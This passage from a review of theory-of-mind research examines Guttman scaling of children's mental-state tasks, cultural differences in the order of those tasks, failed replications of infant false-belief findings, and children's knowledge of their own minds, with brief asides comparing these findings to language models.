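The psychologist Josef Perner objected that children who lack the concept being tested would pass some tasks more often than others. A child who doesn't understand diverse beliefs has no idea where the cat is and may guess, so she would be right half the time. A child who doesn't understand false beliefs has seen the pig in the Band-Aid box, so she answers "a pig" and is nearly always wrong.

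If children who lack the concepts can pass one task by guessing but not another, the scale could show an order of acquisition that doesn't exist. Suppose that half the children in a group have both concepts and half have neither. If the second half guess on diverse beliefs and give the wrong answer, "a pig," on false belief, 75 percent of the group will pass the first task and 50 percent the second. Nobody will pass the second without the first, so the two tasks will form a perfect Guttman scale, even though the children acquired both concepts at the same time.

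The best defense of the scale is that even in its easy tasks, a child who answers from her own point of view gets it wrong. She gives Mr. Jones the snack she likes and sends Linda to the place she guessed. If all children who lack the concepts answer this way, the baselines are close to zero for every task. I expect this to hold only partly, since a guess about where a cat is would surely be easier to set aside than a pig the child has just seen.

 

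Some of the children in Hiller and colleagues' study seem to have guessed, since 57 percent passed the diverse-beliefs task, not far above the half expected from guessing. But those who passed averaged 48 months old, compared with 45 for the whole group, and guessing alone would not produce that difference.

Wellman and Liu acknowledge the more general limitation that any mixed set of items can form a scale if children come to pass them one after another. Sitting up, walking and reading would fit Guttman's rule almost perfectly, though nobody thinks they are steps in one development. Almost any set of tests given to language models would also form a scale if larger models were simply better at everything. The claim that the tasks measure one thing therefore has to rest on their content and matched formats.

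General ability explains part of the scores. Among the typically developing children that Peterson and colleagues tested, scores on an extended version of the scale correlated at .65 with scores on a grammar test. Age still predicted the scores with grammar held constant (a correlation of .37), so the scale measures more than language. But memory and attention also improve with age, and this analysis did not control for them.

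### A different order in Beijing and Shiraz

*Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (Wellman, Fang and colleagues, 2006) compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. The Beijing children passed as many tasks as American children of the same age, but tended to pass the knowledge-access task before the diverse-beliefs task.

This had two possible mundane explanations. Most of the Beijing children had no siblings to disagree with because of China's one-child policy. They had also heard a different story for diverse beliefs, about a coat instead of a pet, which may have been harder. *Developing an Understanding of Mind* (Shahaeian, 2013) reports a study that tested both explanations with 58 children in Shiraz, Iran, and 77 in Brisbane, Australia. Both groups heard the original story about the pet, and nearly half the Iranian children had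 siblings.

The Iranian children still followed the Chinese order, passing knowledge access before diverse beliefs. The clearest evidence comes from children who passed only one of these two tasks. Of the 28 such children in Shiraz, 93 percent had passed knowledge access, while 65 percent of the 23 in Brisbane had passed diverse beliefs. Iranian children without siblings were no more likely than the others to pass knowledge access first. Children in the two countries did not differ reliably in the total number of tasks they passed.

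The evidence that all five tasks form a scale is weaker. The table compares each group with the order the researchers expected for it, and the values in the chance column can be calculated from the other two statistics.

| Children | Fit the order exactly | Reproducibility | Chance reproducibility | Index of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Wellman and Liu | 60 of 75 | .96 | about .91 | .56 |
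| Brisbane | 62 of 77 | .95 | about .91 | .45 |
| Australia, Hiller and colleagues | 49 of 68 | .93 | about .88 | .41 |
| Shiraz | 43 of 58 | .94 | about .92 | .25 |
| Beijing | 68% | .93 | about .91 | .25 |

Only the original American sample exceeds .50 on the index. Shahaeian considers the index too strict when the children are close in age, because nearly all of them then pass the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, and chance alone produces a tidy order. The objection is fair, and a Rasch analysis of the Beijing data did find more order than chance would produce. But for the same reason, such samples can't provide much evidence for the whole sequence. The swap between knowledge access and diverse beliefs is well supported in Iran, mainly by the 28 children who passed only one of the two tasks.

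Shahaeian's explanation for the different order is that many Iranian and Chinese parents stress learning from one's elders and discourage open disagreement, so their children hear a lot about who knows what and less about differences of opinion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar account, adding that parents in China talk with their children more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. In a later study, Shahaeian found that Iranian children understood diverse beliefs less well if their parents reported responding to misbehavior with silence. That fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation, and children who struggle with other people's opinions might provoke more silence from their parents.

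Wellman, Fang and Peterson tested the same Chinese, American and Australian children repeatedly as they grew up, and Shahaeian reports that individual children followed the order typical of their own country. The national orders are therefore unlikely to be only an effect of averaging across children. Children also don't need to understand diverse beliefs before they can understand knowledge access, since children in Shiraz routinely understand knowledge access first.

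This step may be less reliable than the others, even within one country. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* reports that Swedish signing children passed the two tasks equally often.

### Deaf and autistic children

Peterson and colleagues gave the scale to 184 Australian children aged three to 12, and added a sixth task about sarcasm. In this task, a boy promises good weather for a picnic, rain soaks the food, and a girl says it's a lovely day for a picnic. The child being tested has to explain why she said that. Among the 68 typically developing children, 31 percent passed the sarcasm task. Of the 68, 59 fit the six-step order exactly, and the index was .76. Since tasks that nearly everyone passes can distort the analysis, the researchers repeated it with only the four hardest tasks. The index rose to .89, which is the strongest evidence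 for the upper part of the scale.

Deaf children with hearing parents went through the same steps much later. The 31 in the study had started signing late, and at nearly ten years old on average, they passed about as many tasks as typically developing preschoolers. Yet 29 of them fit the usual order. Deaf children whose parents sign with them from birth progress at the normal rate, according to earlier work that Peterson and colleagues cite, so the delay probably comes from missing out on early conversation. Conversation seems to affect how fast children progress and perhaps, as in Iran and China, which of two steps they reach first.

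Autistic children were also delayed, but Peterson and colleagues concluded that these children pass the tasks in a different order, with hidden emotion before false belief. Thirty-five of the 44 autistic children fit that order exactly, with an index of .67. Nine of the 44 passed hidden emotion but failed false belief, compared with one of the 68 typically developing children and none of the deaf children. An earlier study of other autistic children found the same reversal.

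These figures show that the autistic children differed from the others, but not that hidden emotion reliably comes first for them. Twenty-three of them passed hidden emotion and 19 passed false belief. Since nine passed only hidden emotion, five must have passed only false belief. A nine-to-five split could easily arise by chance if the two tasks were equally hard. Among the typically developing children, 15 passed only false belief and one passed only hidden emotion.

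The difference may also come from the story rather than the concept. The hidden-emotion task is about a child whose peers make fun of him. Peterson and colleagues suggest that autistic children may have thought more about such situations because their classmates often tease them, and some also get explicit lessons in social skills. Researchers could check this with a different story, such as one about a disappointing present, which they have already tried with other children.

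The study also included 41 children with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum. Their answers met both Guttman criteria for the autistic order (index .67) and for the usual order (index .66), although the two orders can't both be right. Only seven children had a pattern that fit just one order, five the autistic order and two the usual one. The rest of the data was equally compatible with either.

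## The dispute over false belief in infants

Children understand false beliefs fairly late on the five-step scale, after they understand what other people want and know. Rochat also tied the top level of his ladder, which children reach at four to five years, to this understanding. But in 2005 two psychologists reported that 15-month-old infants already expect people to act on false beliefs. If so, the ability that Rochat used to date his highest level would develop before most children pass the mirror test, which he placed two levels lower.

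### What children answer at three and four

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the standard explicit test in 1983. It works like the Sally-Anne task. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is away. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks, with 591 conditions, and found that children's scores rose from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, gives the approximate figures as fewer than 20 percent correct at two and a half and about half correct a year later. The below-chance scores mean that the youngest children consistently make the same mistake, like those who answer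 "a pig" about the Band-Aid box, rather than guessing.

Age, country and four features of the task, such as whether someone moved the object as a trick, together explained 55 percent of the variation in scores. Children improved with age in every country, on both easier and harder versions of the task. Wellman and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that three-year-olds understand false beliefs and fail only because the task is badly designed.

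Early evidence suggested that children might show an understanding of false belief in where they look before they show it in their answers. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Perner found that children aged three to four and a half often looked toward where a character wrongly believed an object was, though more than half gave the wrong answer when asked. Children younger than two years and 11 months did not look there.

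### Two experiments with infants

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon lowered the age much further. In *Do 15-month-old infants understand false beliefs?* (2005), they used the *violation-of-expectation* method, in which researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants first watched an actor play with a toy, hide it in one of two boxes and later reach into that box. The toy then moved to the other box, and depending on the condition, the actor had a true or false belief about its location. Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. When the actor had a false belief, infants looked longer at a reach toward the toy's real location than at one toward the box where the actor had left it.

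This result has a simpler explanation. Young children tend to expect an ignorant person to get things wrong, so infants who thought only that the actor didn't know where the toy was would also be surprised when the actor reached into the correct box.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, tried to rule this out by measuring *anticipatory looking*, or where a child looks before an action happens. Their film showed a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. A puppet bear hid a ball in the left-hand box, both windows lit up with a chime, and the woman reached through the left-hand window for the ball. The same thing then happened on the right. The researchers kept only children who looked to the right-hand window in time on this trial, since the others might not have understood what the lights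 meant.

Each child then saw one of two endings:

| Version | While the woman watches | After she turns away | Where she should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief 1 | The bear moves the ball from the left box to the right | The bear takes the ball away | Right |
| False belief 2 | The bear puts the ball in the left box | The bear moves the ball to the right box, then takes it away | Left |

When she turned back, the windows lit up again. Of 20 children aged about 25 months, 17 looked first to the window that fit her false belief. They also looked at that window for nearly twice as long as at the other.

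The design rules out several explanations. Because the ball was gone, children couldn't be looking at its real location. In both versions it had last been in the right-hand box, so a child who looked at its last location would be correct in the first version and wrong in the second. And because both boxes were empty, a woman who didn't know where the ball was would be wrong wherever she searched, so her ignorance alone gave children no reason to favor one window. Southgate and colleagues conceded that children might be following a rule that people search where they last saw things, without any idea of belief. They thought this unlikely because toddlers do many other things that seem to require an understanding of minds.

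### Attempts to repeat the results

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Copenhagen and Budapest in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. The team, which included Victoria Southgate and Gergely Csibra, preregistered its analysis and tested 160 children of about 25 months. They used the original film but replaced the sound of the telephone with a bell.

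Seventy of the children were excluded for inattention or other technical reasons. Of the remaining 90, only 49 looked to the correct window on the second practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was. That is 54 percent, about what chance would produce. Twenty-two of these 49 looked to the correct side in the false-belief test.

The practice result matters more than the test result. If children don't predict what the woman will do when she has seen everything, their looks can't show what they think she believes. Kampis and colleagues therefore say that their result is no evidence that two-year-olds lack an understanding of false belief. But the result also weakens the original finding. In 2007, 20 of 31 children passed the practice trial, and if they had all been guessing, 20 or more would pass about one time in 13. The rule for choosing which children to count may therefore never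 have picked out those who were making predictions.

Kampis and colleagues also found a side bias, with children tending to look to the same side in the test as they had in the practice trial. Every child included in the analysis had looked right in practice, so repeating that look was correct in the first version of the test and wrong in the second. Consistent with this bias, the children spent 54 percent of their looking time on the correct window in the first version and 33 percent in the second.

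Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2022) found a similar split with another anticipatory-looking task, which they gave to 185 children at the ages of two, three and four. The children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other, and did not improve with age. Children who simply looked at the object's last location would produce that split. Researchers who used only the first condition would have reported a success.

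Most other attempts with the same method have failed. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only seven of 22 infants looked first at the place where an actor falsely believed an object was. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2007 study and records all three as failures.

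Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018) tried four well-known anticipatory-looking tasks on adults, using the original films and procedures. Only one of the four results held up, and it disappeared when they removed a flaw from the design. Adults understand false beliefs, so the tasks must be at fault. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy also reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies that used various implicit measures, and found that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes.

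Onishi and Baillargeon's method has a somewhat better record, but it is also in doubt. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) could not replicate the finding that 18-month-olds expect a person to act on a false belief. The infants' looking times suggested that they had no clear expectation. The researchers did fully replicate a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance.

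According to Zimmer, a 2019 meta-analysis found higher success rates for violation-of-expectation tasks than for other implicit tasks. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies were more likely to be published if they found large effects. This bias would help explain why 17 of 20 children passed in 2007 and fewer than half did in 2021.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2 is an international consortium that includes researchers who reported the early successes and some who failed to repeat them. Its first study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), tested whether anticipatory looking could detect the difference between someone who knows a fact and someone who doesn't. This should be easier to detect than a false belief, which the study did not test.

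The 47 participating laboratories showed an animated film of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside that exit. The bear follows. While the bear was inside the tunnel, an eye tracker recorded which exit the viewer looked at. Viewers saw four such chases before the test.

In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the *knowledge* condition, the bear sees everything the mouse does. In the *ignorance* condition, the bear goes out through a door at the back before the mouse leaves the tunnel, and comes back after the mouse is in the second box. In both conditions, the bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes for four seconds. A viewer who tracks what the bear knows should look at the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition.

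The main analysis included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, and used only the first test each person saw. These are the shares of looking time that went to the mouse's exit, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. An even split between the exits would be 50 percent.

| Viewers | The bear knows where the mouse is | The bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
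| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted, and even seemed to expect the ignorant bear to choose the wrong exit. The toddlers favored the mouse's exit in both conditions, and more strongly when the bear was ignorant, which is the opposite of what was predicted. The data were about 21 times as likely under a model with a difference between the conditions as under one without. For the toddlers' first looks, that ratio was only 2.4, which is too weak to be conclusive. So toddlers responded differently to the two films, but an understanding of ignorance doesn't explain the difference.

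The film improved on earlier ones. The researchers had to exclude 36 percent of the toddlers, compared with 69 percent in the two-laboratory study. In the last chase before the test, toddlers spent about 62 percent of their looking time on the correct exit, clearly more than chance. A general failure to predict therefore can't explain why they failed the test.

The researchers offer several explanations, none of which they have tested. While the mouse changed boxes, adults glanced back and forth between mouse and bear nearly twice as often as toddlers did, so toddlers may have missed what the bear saw. The knowledge condition also resembled the four earlier chases, so they may have been getting bored. The explanation that credits toddlers with the most understanding is that they recognized the bear's ignorance and watched the mouse's box because they expected the mouse to give the bear a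 hint. Age made no clear difference, and toddlers who had predicted well in the earlier chases did no better than the rest.

The ManyBabies 2 result implies very little directly about false belief, since nobody in the film had a false belief about where the mouse was. It also doesn't show that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds were more likely to gesture toward a toy that was out of reach if their parent had been away when someone put it there. Because two-year-olds show this understanding when they need help, the failure in ManyBabies 2 is mostly evidence against the film as a test for this age group. Toddlers' responses to a false-belief version of the film would be hard to interpret until somebody finds out what went wrong, but the consortium can now reasonably try that version with adults.

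The journal *Child Development* accepted the design before the laboratories collected their data. The finished paper was under review there in 2025, and a university repository still listed it as a preprint in February 2026.

### Competing explanations

Baillargeon and others hold that infants understand false beliefs but that explicit tasks fail to show it. Scott (2012) notes that children fail before about age four when researchers ask a direct question, but succeed in the first three years of life when researchers only observe their responses. To answer the question about Maxi, a child has to work out what the experimenter means and set aside her own knowledge of where the chocolate is. Southgate and colleagues suggest that young children hear "where" and assume the experimenter wants to know where the object is. Three-year-olds do better when somebody eats the object, so that there is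 no real location to name.

This account explains why explicit tasks might underestimate three-year-olds. It explains less well the steady improvement that Wellman and colleagues found even on easier versions, and it depends on the infant results being real. It has some support outside the disputed looking tasks. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers judge people by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location makes a well-meant act fail.

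Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking what others think. One develops early and works quickly but handles only simple cases. The other is flexible but slow, depends on language and self-control, and lets children pass explicit tasks at about four. This would explain why the same child could look to one place and name another. The proposal is testable because the early system should fail in predictable ways, for instance when someone is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is. But its main purpose is to reconcile success in infancy with failure at three, so there is much less need for it if the infant results are unreliable.

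A more cautious view is that young children keep track of what others know before they understand that anyone can believe something false. It fits well with Powell and colleagues' results and with the order of the five-step scale, in which knowledge access comes before false belief. It also fits research on apes and monkeys, which seem to distinguish knowledge from ignorance more reliably than true beliefs from false ones. This view has the best support of the three, although it did not predict what the toddlers in ManyBabies 2 would do.

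Some researchers doubt that the looking tasks measure any understanding of minds. Perner and Ted Ruffman argue that infants could learn that people search for an object where they last saw it. Heyes, who also questioned Gallup's chimpanzee results, argues that infants may look longer at whatever color, shape or movement is new to them. Such explanations are hard to rule out one at a time, because a new control condition usually leaves another one possible. But they are needed only where infants reliably succeed, and nobody has shown that two-year-olds do so on anticipatory looking tasks.

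### Tests that do not agree with one another

Even if every one of these tasks had been replicated, they would also need *convergent validity* to make a good rung. This means that different tests of the same ability give the same results about who has it.

Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) checked this by giving 66 two-year-olds four implicit measures: anticipatory looking, looking time, pupil dilation, and communication with an adult who had a false belief. Anticipatory looking and the communication task did not replicate earlier positive results. Looking time and pupil dilation gave some positive results, but these depended on the order in which children saw the outcomes. Scores on the four measures were not systematically related. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues also found no correlations among the four tasks they gave adults.

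Suppose two tests measure the same ability, and half of a group of toddlers understand false beliefs and always look to the correct place, while the other half look at random. On either test, 75 percent of the group will be correct. About 62.5 percent will be correct on both, compared with about 56 percent if the tests were unrelated. The correlation between the tests would be one third. A study with usable data from 66 toddlers would detect a correlation of that size about three times in four, so a single failure to find one is moderate evidence against a shared ability.

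A low correlation could mean that the tests are too noisy. A single look is weak evidence about an individual toddler, even if the average over hundreds is accurate. The correlation could also be low because the tests measure different things, so that children pass one by understanding a belief and another by reacting to something new. Either way, the tests cannot be treated as equivalent measures of one rung. If they are too noisy, a researcher couldn't tell which children had reached the rung, and if they measure different things, a child's place on the ladder would depend on which test she took.

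Defenders of early competence could reply that all two-year-olds understand false beliefs, so the differences in their scores are only noise and won't correlate across tests. But then nearly all of them should pass, and in the two-laboratory study fewer than half did.

Some evidence does support early competence. *Continuity from an implicit to an explicit understanding of false belief* (Thoermer et al., 2012) reported that infants' looking was related to how the same children later answered explicit tasks. A large study that replicated this result would strengthen the case more than another group of infants passing a single test.

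An implicit measure can even change with age in the opposite direction from the one a developmental ladder assumes. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* used infants' pupils as a measure and reports that nine-month-olds misremembered an object's location in a way that matched what another person had seen. By 18 months, infants remembered the location correctly whatever the other person believed. If researchers counted the influence of someone else's view as a pass, the younger infants would rank higher on the ladder than the older ones.

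## What children know about their own minds

In a few tasks, children answer questions about themselves instead of about Maxi or Sally. The questions cover what a child used to believe, how she found something out, and whether she knows what is in a box. Of the tests developmental psychologists use, these come closest to measuring self-knowledge directly.

### Remembering one's own mistake

One version of the Band-Aid box task is about the child's own earlier belief. The child first says what she expects to find in the box. After she sees the real contents, the experimenter asks what she thought was inside before she looked. Perner and colleagues used this question in 1987, as did Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington in 1988. Many three-year-olds name the real contents, although they said something different moments earlier.

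Children get better at the task with age, but many four-year-olds still get it wrong. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) reports that only 52 percent of 1,231 children between three and five, all tested in one laboratory, answered correctly about themselves.

A child who doesn't understand that beliefs can be false can't attribute a false one to her earlier self. But she might also understand this and have trouble remembering what she believed. According to Wellman and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Harris raised this objection, arguing that to report her old belief, the child has to set aside the correct one she holds now. A 2007 study that Sobel cites offers some support. Preschoolers' scores on false-belief tasks were related to their hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew something all along, but the relation was reliable only when the tasks included questions about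 the child's own beliefs. A child could therefore fail to report her old belief while knowing what she believes now.

### Saying how one knows

In 1988, Gopnik and Peter Graf, and separately Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner, studied whether children know where their knowledge comes from. Children get much better at this between the ages of three and five. Matsui (2006) describes a later experiment by Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik, in which preschoolers found out what was hidden in a tunnel by touching it, seeing it or being told what it was. Three-year-olds could identify the object but generally couldn't explain how they knew.

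Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, found the same difficulty with a simpler task. They let children look into a box, closed the lid, waited five seconds and asked whether they knew which toy was inside. Nearly all correctly said yes. When asked how they knew, children under five gave an adequate reason only 23 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for those aged five to seven. Part of the younger children's difficulty may have been putting an explanation into words.

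Young children also lose track of when they learned something. In a 1994 study by Marjorie Taylor and colleagues, children heard new facts about animals, such as that a tiger's stripes provide camouflage. A few minutes later, 86 percent of four-year-olds and 57 percent of five-year-olds said they had known these facts for a long time.

### Admitting ignorance

Some three-year-olds can say whether they know what is in a box. Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner showed or told one child what a box contained while another child, sitting opposite, learned nothing. Each child then said whether they knew the contents. Half of the three-year-olds judged their own knowledge correctly, as did 94 percent of the four-year-olds and all of the five-year-olds.

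Rohwer and colleagues showed that the result depends heavily on what the child has seen beforehand. They gave 92 Austrian children three tasks, twice each, and asked every time whether the child knew which toy was inside a box. In one task, the experimenter hid a toy that the child had never seen. In another, the child named two toys, and the experimenter hid one of them in the box behind a screen. In the third, the child looked into the box. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

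| Age | Saw no toys (right answer: "no") | Saw two toys, one then hidden ("no") | Saw the toy in the box ("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

A bias toward saying "yes" can't explain the low scores in the middle column, because that bias would have lowered the scores in the first column too. When children claimed to know, the experimenter also asked whether they really knew or were just guessing. Of the 45 children under six who were asked this after seeing two toys, only five ever took back their claim.

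Rohwer and colleagues propose that young children check only whether a plausible answer comes easily to mind. If one does, they take it for knowledge; otherwise they say they don't know. Children might instead be weighing the risk of being wrong, which is fairly low with only two toys. The researchers tested this second explanation with another 101 children, who saw two, three, five or ten toys before the experimenter hid one. A guess would be wrong half the time with two toys and 90 percent of the time with ten, but the number of toys did not reliably change how often children admitted ignorance.

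This explanation also changes what the first column means. A three-year-old who says "no" about a toy she has never seen may say it only because she has no answer to give, without understanding that knowledge depends on having looked. Only 21 percent of children under six could explain why they didn't know, for example by saying that the lid had stayed closed.

A recent study makes the age of the apparent developmental jump between five and six much less certain. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, suspected that children find it odd when an adult who obviously knows what is in the box asks whether the child knows. In their version, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in the box and left the room. A second adult, who had to name the animal to win a sticker, then asked the child for help. The box had a clear window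 on one side. When the child was not supposed to know which animal was inside, the child sat at another side, which had either a blurry window or none.

Three-year-olds admitted their ignorance in 81 percent of trials with the blurry window and 63 percent with no window. They did so in 45 percent of trials when the experimenter asked the question herself and there was no partner to help. The difference between 63 and 45 percent could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether having someone to help matters. But even 45 percent is about twice what Rohwer and colleagues found at that age, though their figure comes from only 16 children. Contrasting a side where one can see with a side where one can't may have made the idea of not knowing easier to grasp.

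The five-year-olds' results are also puzzling because, with the blurry window, they admitted ignorance in 61 percent of trials, less often than the three-year-olds. If this task measured an ability that grows steadily until six, they should have done better. A developmental sequence of tests that includes admitting ignorance would therefore have to specify the version of the task, because children can pass one version years before another.

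### Acting on uncertainty before reporting it

Infants show signs of uncertainty long before they can say "I don't know". Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider had 20-month-olds remember where a toy was hidden and then point to the place. Some could instead ask a parent for help, and they did so selectively, which helped them avoid mistakes. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Goupil and Kouider (2016) studied how infants as young as 12 months behaved after making a choice. The infants persisted longer when the choice was correct, and their brain activity indicated that they detected their own errors.

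Acting on uncertainty requires less than reporting it. When a memory is weak or two answers compete, no option stands out, and this alone can make an infant hesitate or look at her mother. To report her uncertainty, a child must also recognize it as a lack of knowledge, so she needs some idea of what knowing is. Meyer and colleagues draw a similar line between *procedural* metacognition, in which infants respond to their own states of knowledge, and *explicit* metacognition, in which children represent those states as their own.

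A simpler explanation of the infant's response doesn't involve self-knowledge. A strong memory of where the toy went would make her both more likely to choose correctly and more willing to keep searching, even if she never evaluated her choice. Similarly, she may have learned that looking at a parent when she hesitates brings help. The brain recordings are harder to explain this way, but a system can detect a conflict between two responses without having any concept of an error. These results are good evidence that infants' behavior reflects how likely they are to be right, but much weaker evidence that infants know this about themselves.

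Preschoolers sometimes act unsure of something while saying that they know it. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) let three- and four-year-olds tell another person what was in a box. Children who had seen the possible objects but did not know which one was in the box told the person less often than children who knew, and they made more gestures of uncertainty. But when the experimenter asked whether they knew, they tended to say that they did.

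In *Metacognition of Ignorance* (2011), Perner asks whether such children merely struggle with words like "know" or are oblivious to their ignorance. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. In a 2002 study by Bradford Pillow, five-year-olds rated their certainty on a scale without having to use such words. Their average certainty was appropriately low, below 20 percent, for the names of unfamiliar objects, but around 80 percent for which of two colored balls was hidden in a particular place.

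Nonverbal tests aren't always easier, either. In pilot studies by Rohwer and colleagues, children saw a toy cat and a toy dog, one of which then went into a closed house. The child could send in a fish, which only the cat could eat, a bone, which only the dog could eat, or both. Children won a star for sending both and lost a star for sending only one. Until school age, they kept choosing a single food. To succeed, they had to plan for two possibilities at once, whereas the children in Kim and colleagues' study only had to hold back. Whether a measure is implicit or explicit therefore doesn't fully predict how early children succeed on it.

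### One's own mind and other minds

Many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about some of their own very recent mental states, and they have similar trouble with other people's. At about four, a new understanding of the mind changes their answers about both. In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik (1993) concluded from this that children apply one theory to everyone, including themselves, and that adults apply it so expertly that they have the illusion of perceiving their own minds directly, unlike other people's. In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) similarly argued that we know our own attitudes by turning on ourselves the ability we use to read other minds.

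Simulation theorists, including Harris, hold that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their position. On the simplest version of this view, children should understand their own beliefs before other people's. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich separate two abilities that other accounts combine, detecting one's own mental states and reasoning about them. They hold that the two depend on different mechanisms. If they are right, a three-year-old who fails the Band-Aid box question may detect her current beliefs perfectly well and struggle only to reason about a past one.

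The 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues seemed to favor Gopnik. They compared 117 conditions in which researchers asked children about their own false beliefs with 118 similar conditions about someone else's. Scores did not differ reliably, and were virtually identical at the youngest ages. Because of Harris's point about memory, Wellman and colleagues considered this important but not conclusive evidence against accounts in which children understand themselves before they understand others.

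In the earlier analysis, the difference between children's performance on self and other questions appeared to change with age, but the change was not statistically significant. Sobel revisited the question with more data, analyzing 244 conditions from 91 papers and datasets, then the 70 conditions in which the same children answered both questions, and finally the 1,231 children from one laboratory. In all three analyses, younger children did better on the question about themselves, and older children did better on the question about someone else. For the 70 conditions, Sobel's model implies that three-year-olds had about twice the odds of answering correctly about themselves as about another person, and that the advantage reversed at around four.

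The effect is small, and most experiments were too small to detect it reliably. Sobel drew thousands of simulated samples from the 1,231 children. The analysis detected the change with age in only 11 percent of samples with 30 children in each of two age groups, and in 44 percent of samples with 200 in each group. The result does not seem to depend on the order of the questions. The laboratory always asked about the other person first, but Sobel found the same pattern in 37 conditions in which researchers had asked about the child first.

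This is good evidence that children's answers to the two questions do not develop in exactly the same way. It is weaker evidence that children have direct access to their own minds, because three-year-olds find both questions hard, and the one about themselves concerns a belief they no longer hold. Sobel suggests that the youngest children may have some early access to their own knowledge, and that the question about themselves later becomes mainly a test of memory.

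Sobel also cites a 2017 study in which Harris and colleagues looked at how two- and three-year-olds talk about knowledge. The children said "I don't know" more often than "You don't know", and they asked whether other people knew something more often than they asked whether they themselves did. This may mean that children notice their own ignorance before other people's. But a child also has far more reason to tell an adult that she can't answer a question than to tell the adult that he can't.

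Results from tasks about partial ignorance suggest the opposite. In experiments that Beate Sodian and Wimmer published in 1987, one of two differently colored balls was put in a bag without the child seeing which. Between 35 and 50 percent of four-year-olds wrongly claimed to know its color, but only 25 percent said that a puppet in the same position knew. No five- or six-year-old said the puppet knew, though 13 percent of the six-year-olds wrongly claimed to know the color themselves. A child who understood the puppet by imagining her own state should have made the same mistake about the puppet as about herself.

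Rohwer and colleagues suggest this happens because children use different evidence in the two cases. They judge another person's knowledge by whether that person saw the object, and their own by how easily an answer comes to mind. This can also make them more accurate about themselves than about others. If a ball from a container of only blue balls goes into a bag unseen, children under six can infer its color and correctly say they know it. But they deny that another person with the same information knows it, because that person didn't see the ball.

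If this is right, children have something like privileged access, since nobody else can feel how easily an answer comes to them. But when there are two possible toys, relying on that feeling makes their judgments less accurate than an outsider's would be. So if a language model predicts its own behavior no better than other models do, or even worse, researchers should not assume that it lacks private information about itself, because it may be using that information and still getting less accurate results.

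### Which orders hold in the same children

The best evidence for an order comes from two ignorance tasks that Rohwer and colleagues gave to the same 92 children. Seventy-nine were right both times when they had seen no toys, and 47 were right both times when they had seen two toys. These totals mean that at least 32 children passed the easier task and failed the harder one, and at most 13 did the reverse. The order therefore holds for these versions of the task. But if children pass the easier one only because nothing comes to mind, passing it isn't a first step toward understanding ignorance.

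The same children also admitted their ignorance more reliably than they explained it. This difference is partly due to the procedure, because the experimenter asked for an explanation only after a child had correctly admitted ignorance.

Sobel also had answers from the same children about their own and others' false beliefs, but which question is easier changes with age, so the answers don't support a fixed order. Kim and colleagues compared actions and reports in the same preschoolers, and their results fit the idea that children act on uncertainty before they report it.

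The longer sequence, from infants asking for help to four-year-olds recalling a false belief and six-year-olds admitting partial ignorance, is pieced together mainly from ages reported in separate studies. A few researchers have started to connect the stages. A 2025 study cited by Meyer and colleagues reported that toddlers' looking behavior during decisions predicted how well they monitored uncertainty a year later. Kloo and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing minds*, examined the link between early perspective taking and later insight into one's own knowledge, and noted that research on the two had been relatively unconnected. Differences in children's general ability could also produce such links between earlier and later skills.

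## Sudden jumps with scale and the choice of score

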